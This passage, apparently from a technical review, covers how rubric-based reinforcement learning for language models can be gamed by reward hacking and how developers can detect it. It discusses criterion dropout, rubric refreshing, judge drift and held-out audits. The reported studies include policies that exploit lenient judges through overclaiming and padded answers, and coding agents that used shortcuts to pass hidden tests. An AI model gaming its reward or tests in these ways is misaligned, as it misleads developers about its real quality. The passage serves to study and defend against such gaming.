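| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
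| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With 50% dropout, the largest policy scored 2.0 points higher in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 points higher in science. Much of the gain came from criteria that require substance. At step 600, the science policy met 55.9% of the criteria that require a comparison, versus 41.9% without dropout. The gain was smaller for criteria that require an example, at 63.4% versus 59.5%.

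Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With 50% dropout, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak and ended near 53%. The policy trained without dropout had reached 67.5% earlier in its run, so stopping it then would have helped more than dropout did. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't get the reference scores needed to find the peak. Yang and colleagues also continued the largest policy's runs with no dropout and with 50% dropout for two full passes through the data, and the dropout runs stayed ahead.

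Random variation between runs makes the smaller gains uncertain. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. That 3.1-point gap is larger than the 2.0-point medical gain at 8 billion parameters. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing because they are at least twice as large as the gap and appear at both dropout rates.

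The largest medical policy also scored about as well on the training prompts with 50% dropout (97.6% on the full rubrics) as without it (98.0%), but scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge only a random half of each rubric to save money, the trained policy met 2.3 percentage points fewer criteria on average. Omitting criteria can therefore slow real learning, and with a strong judge, that loss may outweigh the benefit of reduced exploitation.

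### Dropping too much, and reweighting instead

Yang and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter medical policy at five dropout rates to find the best one. They also tested POW3R, which keeps all the criteria but changes their weights during training.

| Run | Reference score | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| 20% dropout | 28.7% | 39.5% |
| 30% dropout | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| 40% dropout | 28.5% | 38.5% |
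| 50% dropout | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| 60% dropout | 27.7% | 37.8% |
| POW3R | 27.0% | 42.2% |

At 60%, dropout did worse than no dropout. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the remaining criteria no longer covering every aspect of quality; a rubric of 30 criteria would have only 12 left. Overclaim was still lower than without dropout, which is consistent with a policy that exploited the judge less but also learned less. The best rate was 50%, which is also where f(1 − f), and hence the added noise, is largest. But all the dropout runs lie within 2.4 points of one another, less than the difference between the two identical 4-billion-parameter runs, so the experiment can't establish that 50% is better than 30% or that 60% is harmful.

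Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, designed POW3R to make training more efficient. A criterion that every response in a group meets, or that none meets, has no effect on GRPO's advantages. They found that about half of all criteria, including about half of those with the highest weights, had no such effect for policies that had not yet trained on them. POW3R therefore gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ.

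The method computes the standard deviation of the judge's decisions on each criterion, divides it by the average standard deviation for criteria in the same category, and moves the result halfway toward 1. It limits this factor to between 0.67 and 1.5, then multiplies the criterion's weight by it. Suppose a category has two equally weighted criteria, and that 8 of 16 responses meet the first and 1 meets the second. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.24, so the factors are 1.17 and 0.83, and the first criterion now counts 1.4 times as much as the second.

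In Tyagi and colleagues' own tests on difficult HealthBench prompts, POW3R raised the scores of three small models by 3.7 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.1 to 2.1 for the ordinary weighted sum. Both judges were GPT-5.4 models, nano for the rewards and mini for the tests, so they may share errors that the policy learned to exploit. Yazdani and colleagues found a smaller advantage over the weighted sum, 0.9 points.

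Yang, Tyagi and colleagues suggest that POW3R did badly in their experiment because it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. When a shortcut begins to spread, some responses use it and others don't, so POW3R gives the affected criterion more weight. A simulation by Yazdani and colleagues supports this indirectly. They added judging errors to 30% of the criteria and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched the correct ones, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. At the middle of three error levels, POW3R scored roughly three to four points lower than the ordinary weighted sum on all four datasets.

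Still, Yang and colleagues tested a simplified version of POW3R. RubricHub's criteria have no category labels, so their version couldn't balance categories. It also applied each new factor immediately instead of phasing it in. The result suggests that rapid reweighting with a weak judge is risky, but it comes from one run.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

If several criteria reward the same behaviour, dropping one of them hardly affects the incentive. In an earlier example, a single sentence advising medical care could satisfy three near-duplicate criteria worth three points each. The table compares dropping each of these criteria independently with dropping all three as a block, when f is 0.5.

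| | Independent dropout | Block dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sentence earns nothing | 0.5³ = 12.5% | 50% |
| Average points for the sentence | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If each criterion is dropped with probability f, a requirement repeated in r criteria disappears from the reward with probability f^r under independent dropout and f under block dropout. For a requirement repeated in three criteria, with f = 0.5, independent dropout gives 12.5%. In practice, the method would drop exactly 15 of 30 criteria, which lowers this to 11.2%.

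The sentence earns the same number of points on average either way, but under independent dropout it almost always earns some. That can be enough to reinforce it fully, because if the responses in a group differ only in whether they include the sentence, GRPO produces the same advantages whether the sentence earns three points or nine.

Yang and colleagues found the blocks before training by using a language model to measure how similar the criteria's wording was, linking pairs above a threshold, and splitting very large groups. In a rubric about a common elbow injury in children, this grouped a criterion that required an explanation mentioning loose ligaments with one that required the exact phrase "ligament laxity". But criteria with similar wording don't always have the same requirement. For a question about rolling a die, the procedure grouped "identifies 5 as the only multiple of 5"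 with "identifies the odd outcomes", although an answer could satisfy one without the other.

Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across the two subjects and three policy sizes, and its overclaim was 1.3 to 3.4 points lower. The largest gain, 2.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, is unreliable because it compares only the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower. All six reported comparisons favour block dropout, so it probably helps somewhat, but these runs don't show by how much.

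### What rotation can detect

Because the judge grades the omitted criteria too, rotation could also provide an internal check for exploitation with little extra work. This is an inference from how the method works, and Yang and colleagues did not test it.

To check whether the policy improves more on rewarded criteria than on omitted ones, a developer would have to let it learn from a step, generate new responses to the same prompts and compare the gains on both sets. Comparing scores on the original responses wouldn't help, because the method chooses the rewarded criteria at random and those responses should do equally well on both sets. Suppose the policy meets 50% of both sets before the step, then 70% of the rewarded criteria and 62% of the omitted ones afterwards. Random selection makes the two sets equally difficult on average, which writers of school audit questions can rarely guarantee,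 so the 8-point gap would estimate how much of the improvement was specific to the rewarded criteria.

The gap between scores on rewarded and omitted criteria would understate the inflation, because scores on the omitted criteria can be inflated too. Every criterion is rewarded eventually, near-duplicates of an omitted criterion may still count toward the reward, and generic criteria are rewarded on other prompts. The same judge also grades both sets, so a phrase that it wrongly credits can raise both scores.

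The medical results suggest how much such a check could miss. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 97.6% on its full training rubrics late in the run. Even if it had scored 100% on the rewarded half, it would have scored about 95% on the omitted half, so the gap between them was at most five points. Yet overclaim on the test prompts was 37%. Rotating judges as well as criteria would help only if the judges made different mistakes, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that using different models doesn't guarantee this.

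Rotation also cannot detect the loss of a quality that no criterion in the pool measures. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed mostly rewarded including content, and a random half of such a rubric will on average be just as unbalanced. Criteria that measure something different and are never used in the reward can reveal more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical policy whose score for covering each HealthBench prompt's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training. Over the same run, its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which were never part of the reward, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

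## Replacing criteria without losing comparability

Rotation only changes which existing criteria count, so it can't penalise a fault that nobody foresaw. A refresh adds or replaces criteria in response to what the policy now writes. For example, if the policy has started padding its answers about fever with lists of rare diseases, a developer could add a criterion that deducts points for this. However, scores from before and after the refresh don't measure the same thing.

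### Writing criteria from pairs of responses

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had a language model write new criteria at every training step. They began with human-written rubrics of about 10 criteria per prompt for everyday requests and 18 for expert science and mathematics problems. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The procedure has four steps for each prompt.

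1. It pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a comparison model, which is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, reads each pair, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions tell it to watch for responses that exploit loopholes.
3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
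4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

At the next step, the procedure starts again from the human-written rubric.

Comparing two responses can expose a fault that the rubric misses. In one example, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn full marks, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

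Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. They prove that the error in the training gradient, the direction in which an update moves the policy's parameters, is at most

G × (total size of the missing weights)

where G depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. However, the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight, so a badly chosen new criterion could increase the error.

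The table compares fixed human-written rubrics with the two versions of the method. Win rates are against the model before training.

| Test | Evaluator | Fixed rubric | Pairs with starting policy | Pairs with previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests, rubric score | GPT-4.1-mini | 61.0 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Everyday requests, win rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Expert problems, rubric score | GPT-4.1-mini | 39.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
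| Expert problems, win rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer key | 36.2 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Answer key | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

The rubric scores come from the judge that supplied the rewards, so they are weak evidence of better quality. The win rates come from a model outside the training loop and show larger gains. Scores on the two tests with answer keys are the hardest to inflate, but their gains are small. On GPQA-Diamond, the larger gain amounts to fewer than four of the test's 198 questions.

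Among the public benchmarks, the biggest gain over fixed rubrics was on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After correcting for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably explain much of the gain.

### Keeping the criteria that separate responses

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) developed a method that can keep new criteria for later training steps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model read search results on each question and wrote a set of permanent criteria. At each training step, the model being trained wrote eight reports per question. GPT-4.1 compared the reports and the searches behind them, and could propose up to five new criteria. Some rewarded strengths, and others penalised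 faults, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate.

GPT-4.1-mini then graded the reports. After each step, the system deleted any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. It kept at most five of the rest, choosing those with the most varied scores.

Shao and colleagues illustrated the benefit by training a model on a single request for a survey of a research field. The only starting criterion was that the survey mention the field's first paper. Some responses contained Python code, which this criterion did not penalise. The evolving criteria penalised the code, and it became less common.

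In the main experiment, leaving out the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the evolving criteria probably account for only a small part of the improvement.

The evaluators for the 2-point gain were largely independent of training. All three benchmarks have rubrics that people wrote or checked, and none uses the training judge. Gemini models grade two of them. The third, HealthBench, is less independent because GPT-4.1 graded it and also wrote the new criteria.

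The rule for keeping criteria can also hide progress. Scores on a pass/fail criterion vary most when half the responses meet it. The rule therefore tends to keep criteria that the policy meets about half the time and drop those the policy has mastered. The points from evolving criteria could stay near the middle of the scale even while the policy steadily improves.

### Replacing only mastered criteria

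In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) limited how much of the rubric could change. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts, generating eight per request. A criterion could be replaced only when all eight scripts earned full marks on it, since it then had no effect on GRPO's advantages. GPT-5.4 replaced up to three such criteria at a time with new ones worth the same number of points. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, graded the same eight scripts on the new criteria before the policy update.

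Tian and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods to the same task, Meta Policy Optimization and the method from *DR Tulu*. Meta Policy Optimization revises a rubric shared by many prompts after analysing scored responses. The table compares each method with a fixed rubric of the same kind, either one per request or one for all requests of a type. Each score is out of 100 and is the average of four training runs.

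| Method | Score | Fixed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Replace mastered criteria with penalties for flaws | 75.80 | 71.98 |
| Replace mastered criteria with rewards for good qualities | 73.96 | 71.98 |
| Revise a shared rubric five times | 73.89 | 72.81 |
| Adapted *DR Tulu* method | 70.37 | 71.98 |
| Adapted Meta Policy Optimization | 71.61 | 72.81 |

Penalties for flaws worked best, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that ordinary rubrics put about 90% of their weight on what a response includes. The two adapted methods did worse than no refresh, so changing criteria during training doesn't automatically help. The comparison may be unfair to them, though. For instance, the *DR Tulu* method normally draws on web searches, which this task didn't involve.

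GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, although it graded them on 12 fixed measures not used in training. Better evidence comes from five doctoral students, who compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method produced them. They preferred the script from the refreshed criteria in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine.

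### How often to refresh

Refreshing criteria too rarely leaves the policy training on ones that no longer distinguish its responses. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that updating rubrics once per pass through the data is too slow to keep up with a changing policy, so it updates them within each training step. But none of the experiments described here changes only the refresh frequency. In Tian and colleagues' study, for example, the method that replaced mastered criteria whenever they appeared beat five scheduled revisions, but it also used a separate rubric for each request.

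They did test the effect of a single scheduled revision. They trained two copies of the policy from the same checkpoint, one with the old shared rubric and one with the revised rubric. The copy trained with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. A developer could use the same design to check whether a planned revision helps before applying it to the main run.

Replacing criteria too readily can also discard useful ones, because a small group of scripts can all earn full marks by luck and make a criterion look mastered. When Tian and colleagues repeated their check with only four of each group's eight scripts, they wrongly found 13.2% of the time that every script had full marks. With six scripts, the figure was 4.7%.

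*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses the responses to decide what to update. If their scores differ enough to be informative, the method uses them to train the policy. If the rubric fails to distinguish them, the method uses them to help train the rubric writer. If the responses have become too similar, the method leaves them out of the policy's updates.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge

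The methods of Rezaei, Shao and Tian and their colleagues keep the model that writes criteria fixed. Other methods train it too, so that it gets better at finding the policy's weaknesses. *EvoRubric* (2026) rewards the rubric writer for proposing valid criteria that distinguish responses. Rewarding it only for distinguishing responses would be risky, because a pointless criterion, such as whether an answer mentions fluids before paracetamol, can do that too, so a separate checker rejects invalid criteria. The checker, the grader and a base set of criteria stay fixed while everything else changes.

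*ARCO* (2026) warns of a worse failure. It trains an evaluator to write rubrics and score each step of a long task so that the step scores add up to the final outcome. Without a KL penalty to keep its rubrics close to ordinary language, the evaluator could learn to write meaningless text that still produces the right totals, and it would look accurate by its own training measure.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train a rubric writer and a judge to predict which of two responses preference labels favour. Training both at once is unstable because each has to adapt to the other's changes, so their system, Rubric-ARM, alternates between them, starting with the judge and keeping one fixed while the other trains. It averaged 74.8 on tests of preference prediction, compared with 70.1 for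 an earlier system whose two parts learned separately from examples. Both parts of Rubric-ARM are trained before the policy, so they don't keep adapting to it. But they learn from preference labels, an outside standard that a system learning only from its own policy's responses lacks.

### Collecting fresh preferences

Refreshing a rubric resembles the older practice of collecting new human preferences on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies this way about once a week. The new comparisons cover the kinds of response the policy now writes, where the old reward model is least reliable. *DeepSeekMath* applied the same idea without new human judgments.

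More frequent retraining may bring diminishing returns. In Gao and colleagues' untested formula, the benefit of dividing a run into k stages grows with log k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The formula may not apply to rubrics.

Scores from two reward models are even harder to compare than scores from two rubrics. A reward model usually learns from the formula

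P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Adding 5 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so the model's zero point is arbitrary. If the old model gave last month's policy an average of 1.7 and the new model gives this month's policy 2.1, the difference says nothing about whether the policy improved. Both models would have to score the same responses.

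### Splitting a change into learner and rubric parts

Schools have a similar difficulty when they replace a test, so they need to link the old and new scores. They can mark last year's written answers again, but they can't give this year's questions to last year's pupils as they were then. A developer who has saved old checkpoints and responses can do both. The developer can therefore compare two rubrics without assuming that any shared question kept its difficulty, which is the assumption that creates the identification problem in schools. The method below is inferred from research on linking tests and is not an established procedure for rubric training.

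Suppose the four-point dosing criterion in the fever rubric requires only a statement that the dose depends on weight, and a developer replaces it with one that requires a correct dose. The table gives invented figures for the share of answers that meet each criterion at two checkpoints.

| Criterion | Weight | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs | 5 | 80% | 100% |
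| Says that the dose depends on weight (old) | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Gives a correct dose (new) | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Advises giving fluids often | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Uses plain words | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Grading both checkpoints with both rubrics gives four average scores, in points out of 15.

| | Old rubric | New rubric | Effect of changing the rubric |
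|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| Later checkpoint | 14 | 11 | −3 |
| Effect of learning | +3 | +1 | |

If the developer switches rubrics at the later checkpoint and looks only at the current score, it reads 11 both times and the policy seems to have learned nothing. The full table shows that it did improve. There are two ways to split the apparent change of zero:

- Measured with the new rubric, learning added 1 point and the change of rubric removed 1.
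- Measured with the old rubric, learning added 3 points and the change of rubric removed 3.

Both are arithmetically correct. Averaging them gives +2 for learning and −2 for the rubric, but this hides the fact that the policy gained 2 points by mentioning weight more often and none by giving better doses. If the new rubric describes quality better, the gain of 1 is the better estimate of improvement. A developer should therefore report all four scores.

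Tian and colleagues have real data of this kind but did not split the change this way. For 940 cases in which they had replaced mastered criteria, they generated new scripts from two checkpoints, one halfway through training and one at the end. The judge graded each script on both the old and the new criteria. The table gives the average mark on each set of criteria as a percentage of the maximum for that set.

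| | Old criteria | New criteria | Effect of changing the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 94.3 | 90.6 | −3.7 |
| End of training | 95.7 | 93.1 | −2.6 |
| Effect of learning | +1.4 | +2.5 | |

Comparing the halfway score on the old criteria with the final score on the new criteria would suggest a fall of 1.2 points, even though scores rose on both sets. Scores rose more on the new criteria, but there was also more room to improve, and the policy gained about a quarter of the marks it had been missing on each set. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that the policy learned the new criteria in particular. The training judge did the grading, so these gains may be somewhat inflated.

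The same data give a reason to keep grading scripts on retired criteria. When the criteria were replaced, all eight scripts had full marks on them. Halfway through training, all eight scripts had full marks on the old criteria in only 56% of the new groups. The policy may have partly forgotten those requirements, or some of the original groups may have earned full marks by luck. The figure was 66% by the end of training, which is evidence against steady forgetting.

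### Choosing what to regrade

The way a developer writes new criteria can bias the comparison. A language model that reads only the current policy's responses will tend to write criteria about faults the policy has now and omit those it has since lost, so the new rubric will make the later checkpoint look worse than it should. Rezaei and colleagues' comparisons with the starting policy should reduce this bias, especially if the language model isn't told which response came from which policy.

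Developers who change criteria at every step have no single pair of old and new rubrics to compare. They could choose a few hundred prompts, save copies of the rubrics at intervals, and grade each checkpoint's saved responses with every copy. With 300 prompts, 10 checkpoints and 5 rubric versions, this would take 15,000 gradings, whereas Tian and colleagues' fixed-rubric training needed about 85,500 calls to the judge across three types of video. Regrading the first checkpoint's responses with the latest rubric also avoids adding up many small adjustments, whose errors can accumulate.

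Saving the responses is better than relying on regenerating them, especially for a policy that searches the web. When Shao and colleagues sent the same queries to Google twice in quick succession, an average of 7.7 of the top 10 results were the same. When the queries were sent a week apart, the average fell to 6.0. The quality of new reports from an old checkpoint would therefore depend partly on what the search engine returned.

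Regrading shows how much of a score change comes from the rubric, but not whether either rubric measures the target. If a policy has learned a phrase that the judge wrongly credits under both rubrics, both scores will rise.

### Catching changes in the judge

The judge can also change during a long project, for example because a provider updates the model or a developer rewrites its instructions. To detect this, a developer can regularly regrade the same old responses with the same rubric. Because the responses and criteria stay the same, any change in scores beyond ordinary noise must come from the judge.

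Suppose the old judge gave the earlier checkpoint's answers in the fever example 11 points under the old rubric, and the new judge gives the same answers 12. The developer should then regrade all four combinations of checkpoint and rubric with the new judge before splitting the change, because the gap between the judges may differ from one combination to another.

Average scores vary slightly even when the judge and the responses stay the same. Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same responses twice, and the average went from 37.67 to 37.51 on HealthBench and from 66.18 to 66.43 on ResearchQA. A shift of several points on a similar set would therefore suggest a real change in the judge, although two gradings are too few to set an exact threshold. A small change in the average can also hide larger changes that cancel out, such as a judge becoming more lenient on warning signs and stricter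 on dosing, so it helps to compare the results for each criterion.

Using a dated version of a model, as Shao and colleagues did for their training judge, prevents some of these changes. But even a frozen judge can score new kinds of response too highly, and regrading old responses won't reveal this. If the judge is also being trained, the fixed set should include responses from both early and late in training, and the developer should keep all of them out of the judge's training data.

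### When people change their criteria

Human graders also change their criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It means that people can't fully settle what they want before seeing the model's outputs.

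Shifts in raters' standards complicate both fresh preferences and human checks on a judge. If raters become stricter about padding after reading hundreds of long answers, a policy's scores may stay flat even though it is steadily improving. A developer can measure the shift by mixing some old responses in with the new ones, without telling raters which are old, and comparing the old responses' new grades with their original ones.

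The remedy depends on why the grades moved. If the raters were tired or careless, they need rest or retraining, and their earlier grades can stand. If they noticed a fault they had overlooked before, their new grades may be closer to the target. The developer should then write the new standard into the rubric and have the raters regrade the old responses, because adjusting the new grades to match the old ones would discard what the raters learned.

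## Designing a held-out audit for preference training

A developer who wants to check a rising training score needs a second measurement that training hasn't directly raised, as American states had in NAEP. Researchers have tested most parts of such an audit separately, but none of the studies cited here combined them all, so the complete design below is a proposal.

### Choosing what to hold out

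A rubric score depends on the prompts, the criteria, the judge and the form of the judgment. A developer can keep any of these out of training and use it only in the audit.

| Held out | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Answers memorised for the training prompts | Judging errors and missing criteria, which affect new prompts too | Low: new prompts, graded by the training judge |
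| Judge | Credit for criteria that the answers don't meet | Qualities that no criterion covers, and errors that both judges make | Moderate: a better judge for a few hundred or thousand answers |
| Criteria | Gains limited to the rewarded criteria, and losses that only the held-out criteria cover | Qualities on neither list | Moderate to high: experts' time, or a weaker reward if the criteria come from the existing pool |
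| Format (people compare whole answers) | Losses in qualities that nobody wrote down | Faults that people can't see, such as a wrong dose, or that they enjoy, such as flattery | High: hundreds of comparisons |

Most of the studies described here test the policy on new prompts. On its own this is the weakest check, because a phrase that fools the judge on one prompt will probably fool it on others.

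A held-out judge needs testing before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate judges with their panel of frontier models and found that size was a poor predictor of agreement. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, less than two percentage points below the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, and nearly all its errors were lenient.

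An expensive judge is affordable in an audit because an audit needs far fewer gradings than training. *Rubric Dropout* gives prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its reference judge, and $0.15 and $0.60 for its training judge. Suppose each grading takes 4,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. A 600-step run that grades 1,024 responses per step would cost about $920 with the training judge and $21,000 with the reference judge. Auditing 1,760 responses with the reference judge would cost about $61 per checkpoint.

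Developers can withhold a random fifth of each rubric for the whole run, keeping near-duplicates together. Because the selection is random, the withheld criteria are about as hard as the rewarded ones, but they miss the same qualities. Alternatively, experts who haven't seen the rubric can write separate criteria. Some of these should cover neglected qualities, like content audit questions in schools. Others should check a rewarded quality in a new way, like style audit questions, for example by testing the dose itself. A reward model has no criteria to withhold, but a developer could train a second one on other people's preferences and use it only for audits.

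Comparisons of whole answers are most useful when people make them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models compared answers without a rubric. For medicine, both usually picked the untrained model's answers over the trained policy's, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. For science, one picked the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so a developer could have concluded that training made the answers better or worse, depending on which judge they used.

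### The audit statistic

Let S(t) be the average training score at step t and A(t) the average audit score. The audit statistic is the change in the first minus the change in the second:

D(t) = [S(t) − S(0)] − [A(t) − A(0)]

The audit compares score gains, as researchers did with state tests and NAEP, so any constant difference in strictness cancels out. As a further precaution, *Rubric Dropout* ignores the size of the gap between its two judges and checks only whether their scores diverge. A reference judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still produce a false divergence, so Yang and colleagues also examined the disputed criteria and the answers.

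An audit that changes the prompts, judge and criteria at once can show that scores are inflated, but not why. A developer can find the cause by changing one of them at a time, as in this invented example.

| Measurement | Start | Later | Gain | Lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, training judge, rewarded criteria | 40 | 70 | 30 | |
| New prompts, training judge, rewarded criteria | 40 | 66 | 26 | 4 |
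| New prompts, reference judge, rewarded criteria | 35 | 53 | 18 | 8 |
| New prompts, reference judge, held-out criteria | 30 | 39 | 9 | 9 |

The training score rose by 30 points and the score on the strictest audit by 9, so D is 21. Of this, 4 points come from learning the particular prompts, 8 from errors by the judge and 9 from progress limited to the rewarded criteria. The breakdown depends somewhat on the order in which the changes are made. The last row also assumes the developer withheld criteria at random, because 10 points gained on easy criteria may not mean the same as 10 points on hard ones.

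### What held-out criteria revealed

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the clearest evidence that held-out criteria can expose damage. After 300 training steps on RubricHub's medical rubrics, its Qwen3-4B policy scored higher on coverage but much lower on held-out criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage is measured with the HealthBench criteria written for each prompt, which are similar to the training rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in the reward, graded the answers on both sets of criteria. In the last column, S is coverage and A is the held-out score.

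| Training method | Coverage | Held-out criteria | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 33.6 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| One overall rating for the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Criteria grouped so that all in a group must be met | 35.0 | 36.8 | 25.7 |

The last method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group of criteria as one description, with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all of the group's credit. It lost much less on the held-out criteria than the weighted sum did and gained more coverage. This suggests that the weighted sum's loss came partly from letting easy criteria make up for a missed important one. Length explains little of the loss, since answers under the lower limit were 42% shorter but scored about the same on the held-out criteria.

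The policy trained on the weighted sum answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

The physicians' criteria may favour cautious answers, so some of the fall may not be damage. According to the paper, the untrained model did well on them by being conservative while failing most of the criteria for each prompt. But when the same base model was trained on RubricHub's written example answers instead of with rewards, it scored 66.3 on the held-out criteria and its HealthBench score also rose. Better coverage therefore doesn't require such a loss. The two sets of criteria differ in content and difficulty, so the direction of D is more informative here than its exact size.

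In a repeat with three runs, the held-out score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and then to 23.8 by the end, so an audit that started at step 100 would have missed most of the fall. Holding out the criteria but not the judge would also have understated the loss. A judge from the training judge's family measured a smaller loss than DeepSeek did, and after training it accepted answers that DeepSeek rejected on nearly half of the held-out criteria, up from about a quarter before.

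The result also varied by subject. Under the weighted sum, scores for appropriateness, which the reward did not include, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A developer who trains on several subjects should audit each one separately.

### Audits that share the flaw

An audit can miss a problem if its judge has the same weakness as the training judge. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge. When they trained a policy on instruction-following tasks with a bias toward self-praise, it scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 without the bias. But its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, was higher with the bias (10.5) than without it (8.5). An auditor who used only Arena-Hard would have preferred the damaged policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the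 Arena-Hard judge also favors the habits the policy learned.

Held-out tests in programming have similar limits, even though a computer can check them exactly. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents some tests and hid others. In three cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both sets because the test cases were badly distributed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without any reward hacking, so its monitor checks for specific signs, such as values copied from the visible tests. An auditor of rubric training should likewise read a sample of the answers behind any divergence.

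### How many prompts the audit needs

For each prompt, the developer can calculate the change in the training score minus the change in the audit score. D is the average of these values when both scores come from the audit prompts. If their standard deviation is s and there are n prompts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × s / √n

With s = 0.30 and 300 prompts, the margin is 3.4 points out of 100. However, a true change of exactly 3.4 points would exceed that margin only about half the time. To detect a true change of size δ with 80% probability, the audit needs

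n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ)²

prompts, or about 1,760 for a change of 2 points.

| Prompts | 95% margin, in points | Change detected 80% of the time, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,760 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The value of 0.30 for s is only an assumption, so a developer should estimate s from the first two checkpoints. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces s. If the gap between the two scores on a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.30 at each checkpoint and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, the change in the gap also has a standard deviation of 0.30. With fresh prompts each time, the correlation would be zero and the audit would need twice as many prompts per checkpoint.

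Generating several answers per prompt helps less than adding prompts, so it makes sense only if good prompts are scarce. Suppose that 0.05 of the variance of 0.09 comes from differences between prompts and 0.04 from randomness in the answers. Four answers per prompt would reduce the total variance to 0.06 and the number of prompts needed from 1,760 to about 1,180, but the judge would have to grade about 4,700 answers at each checkpoint.

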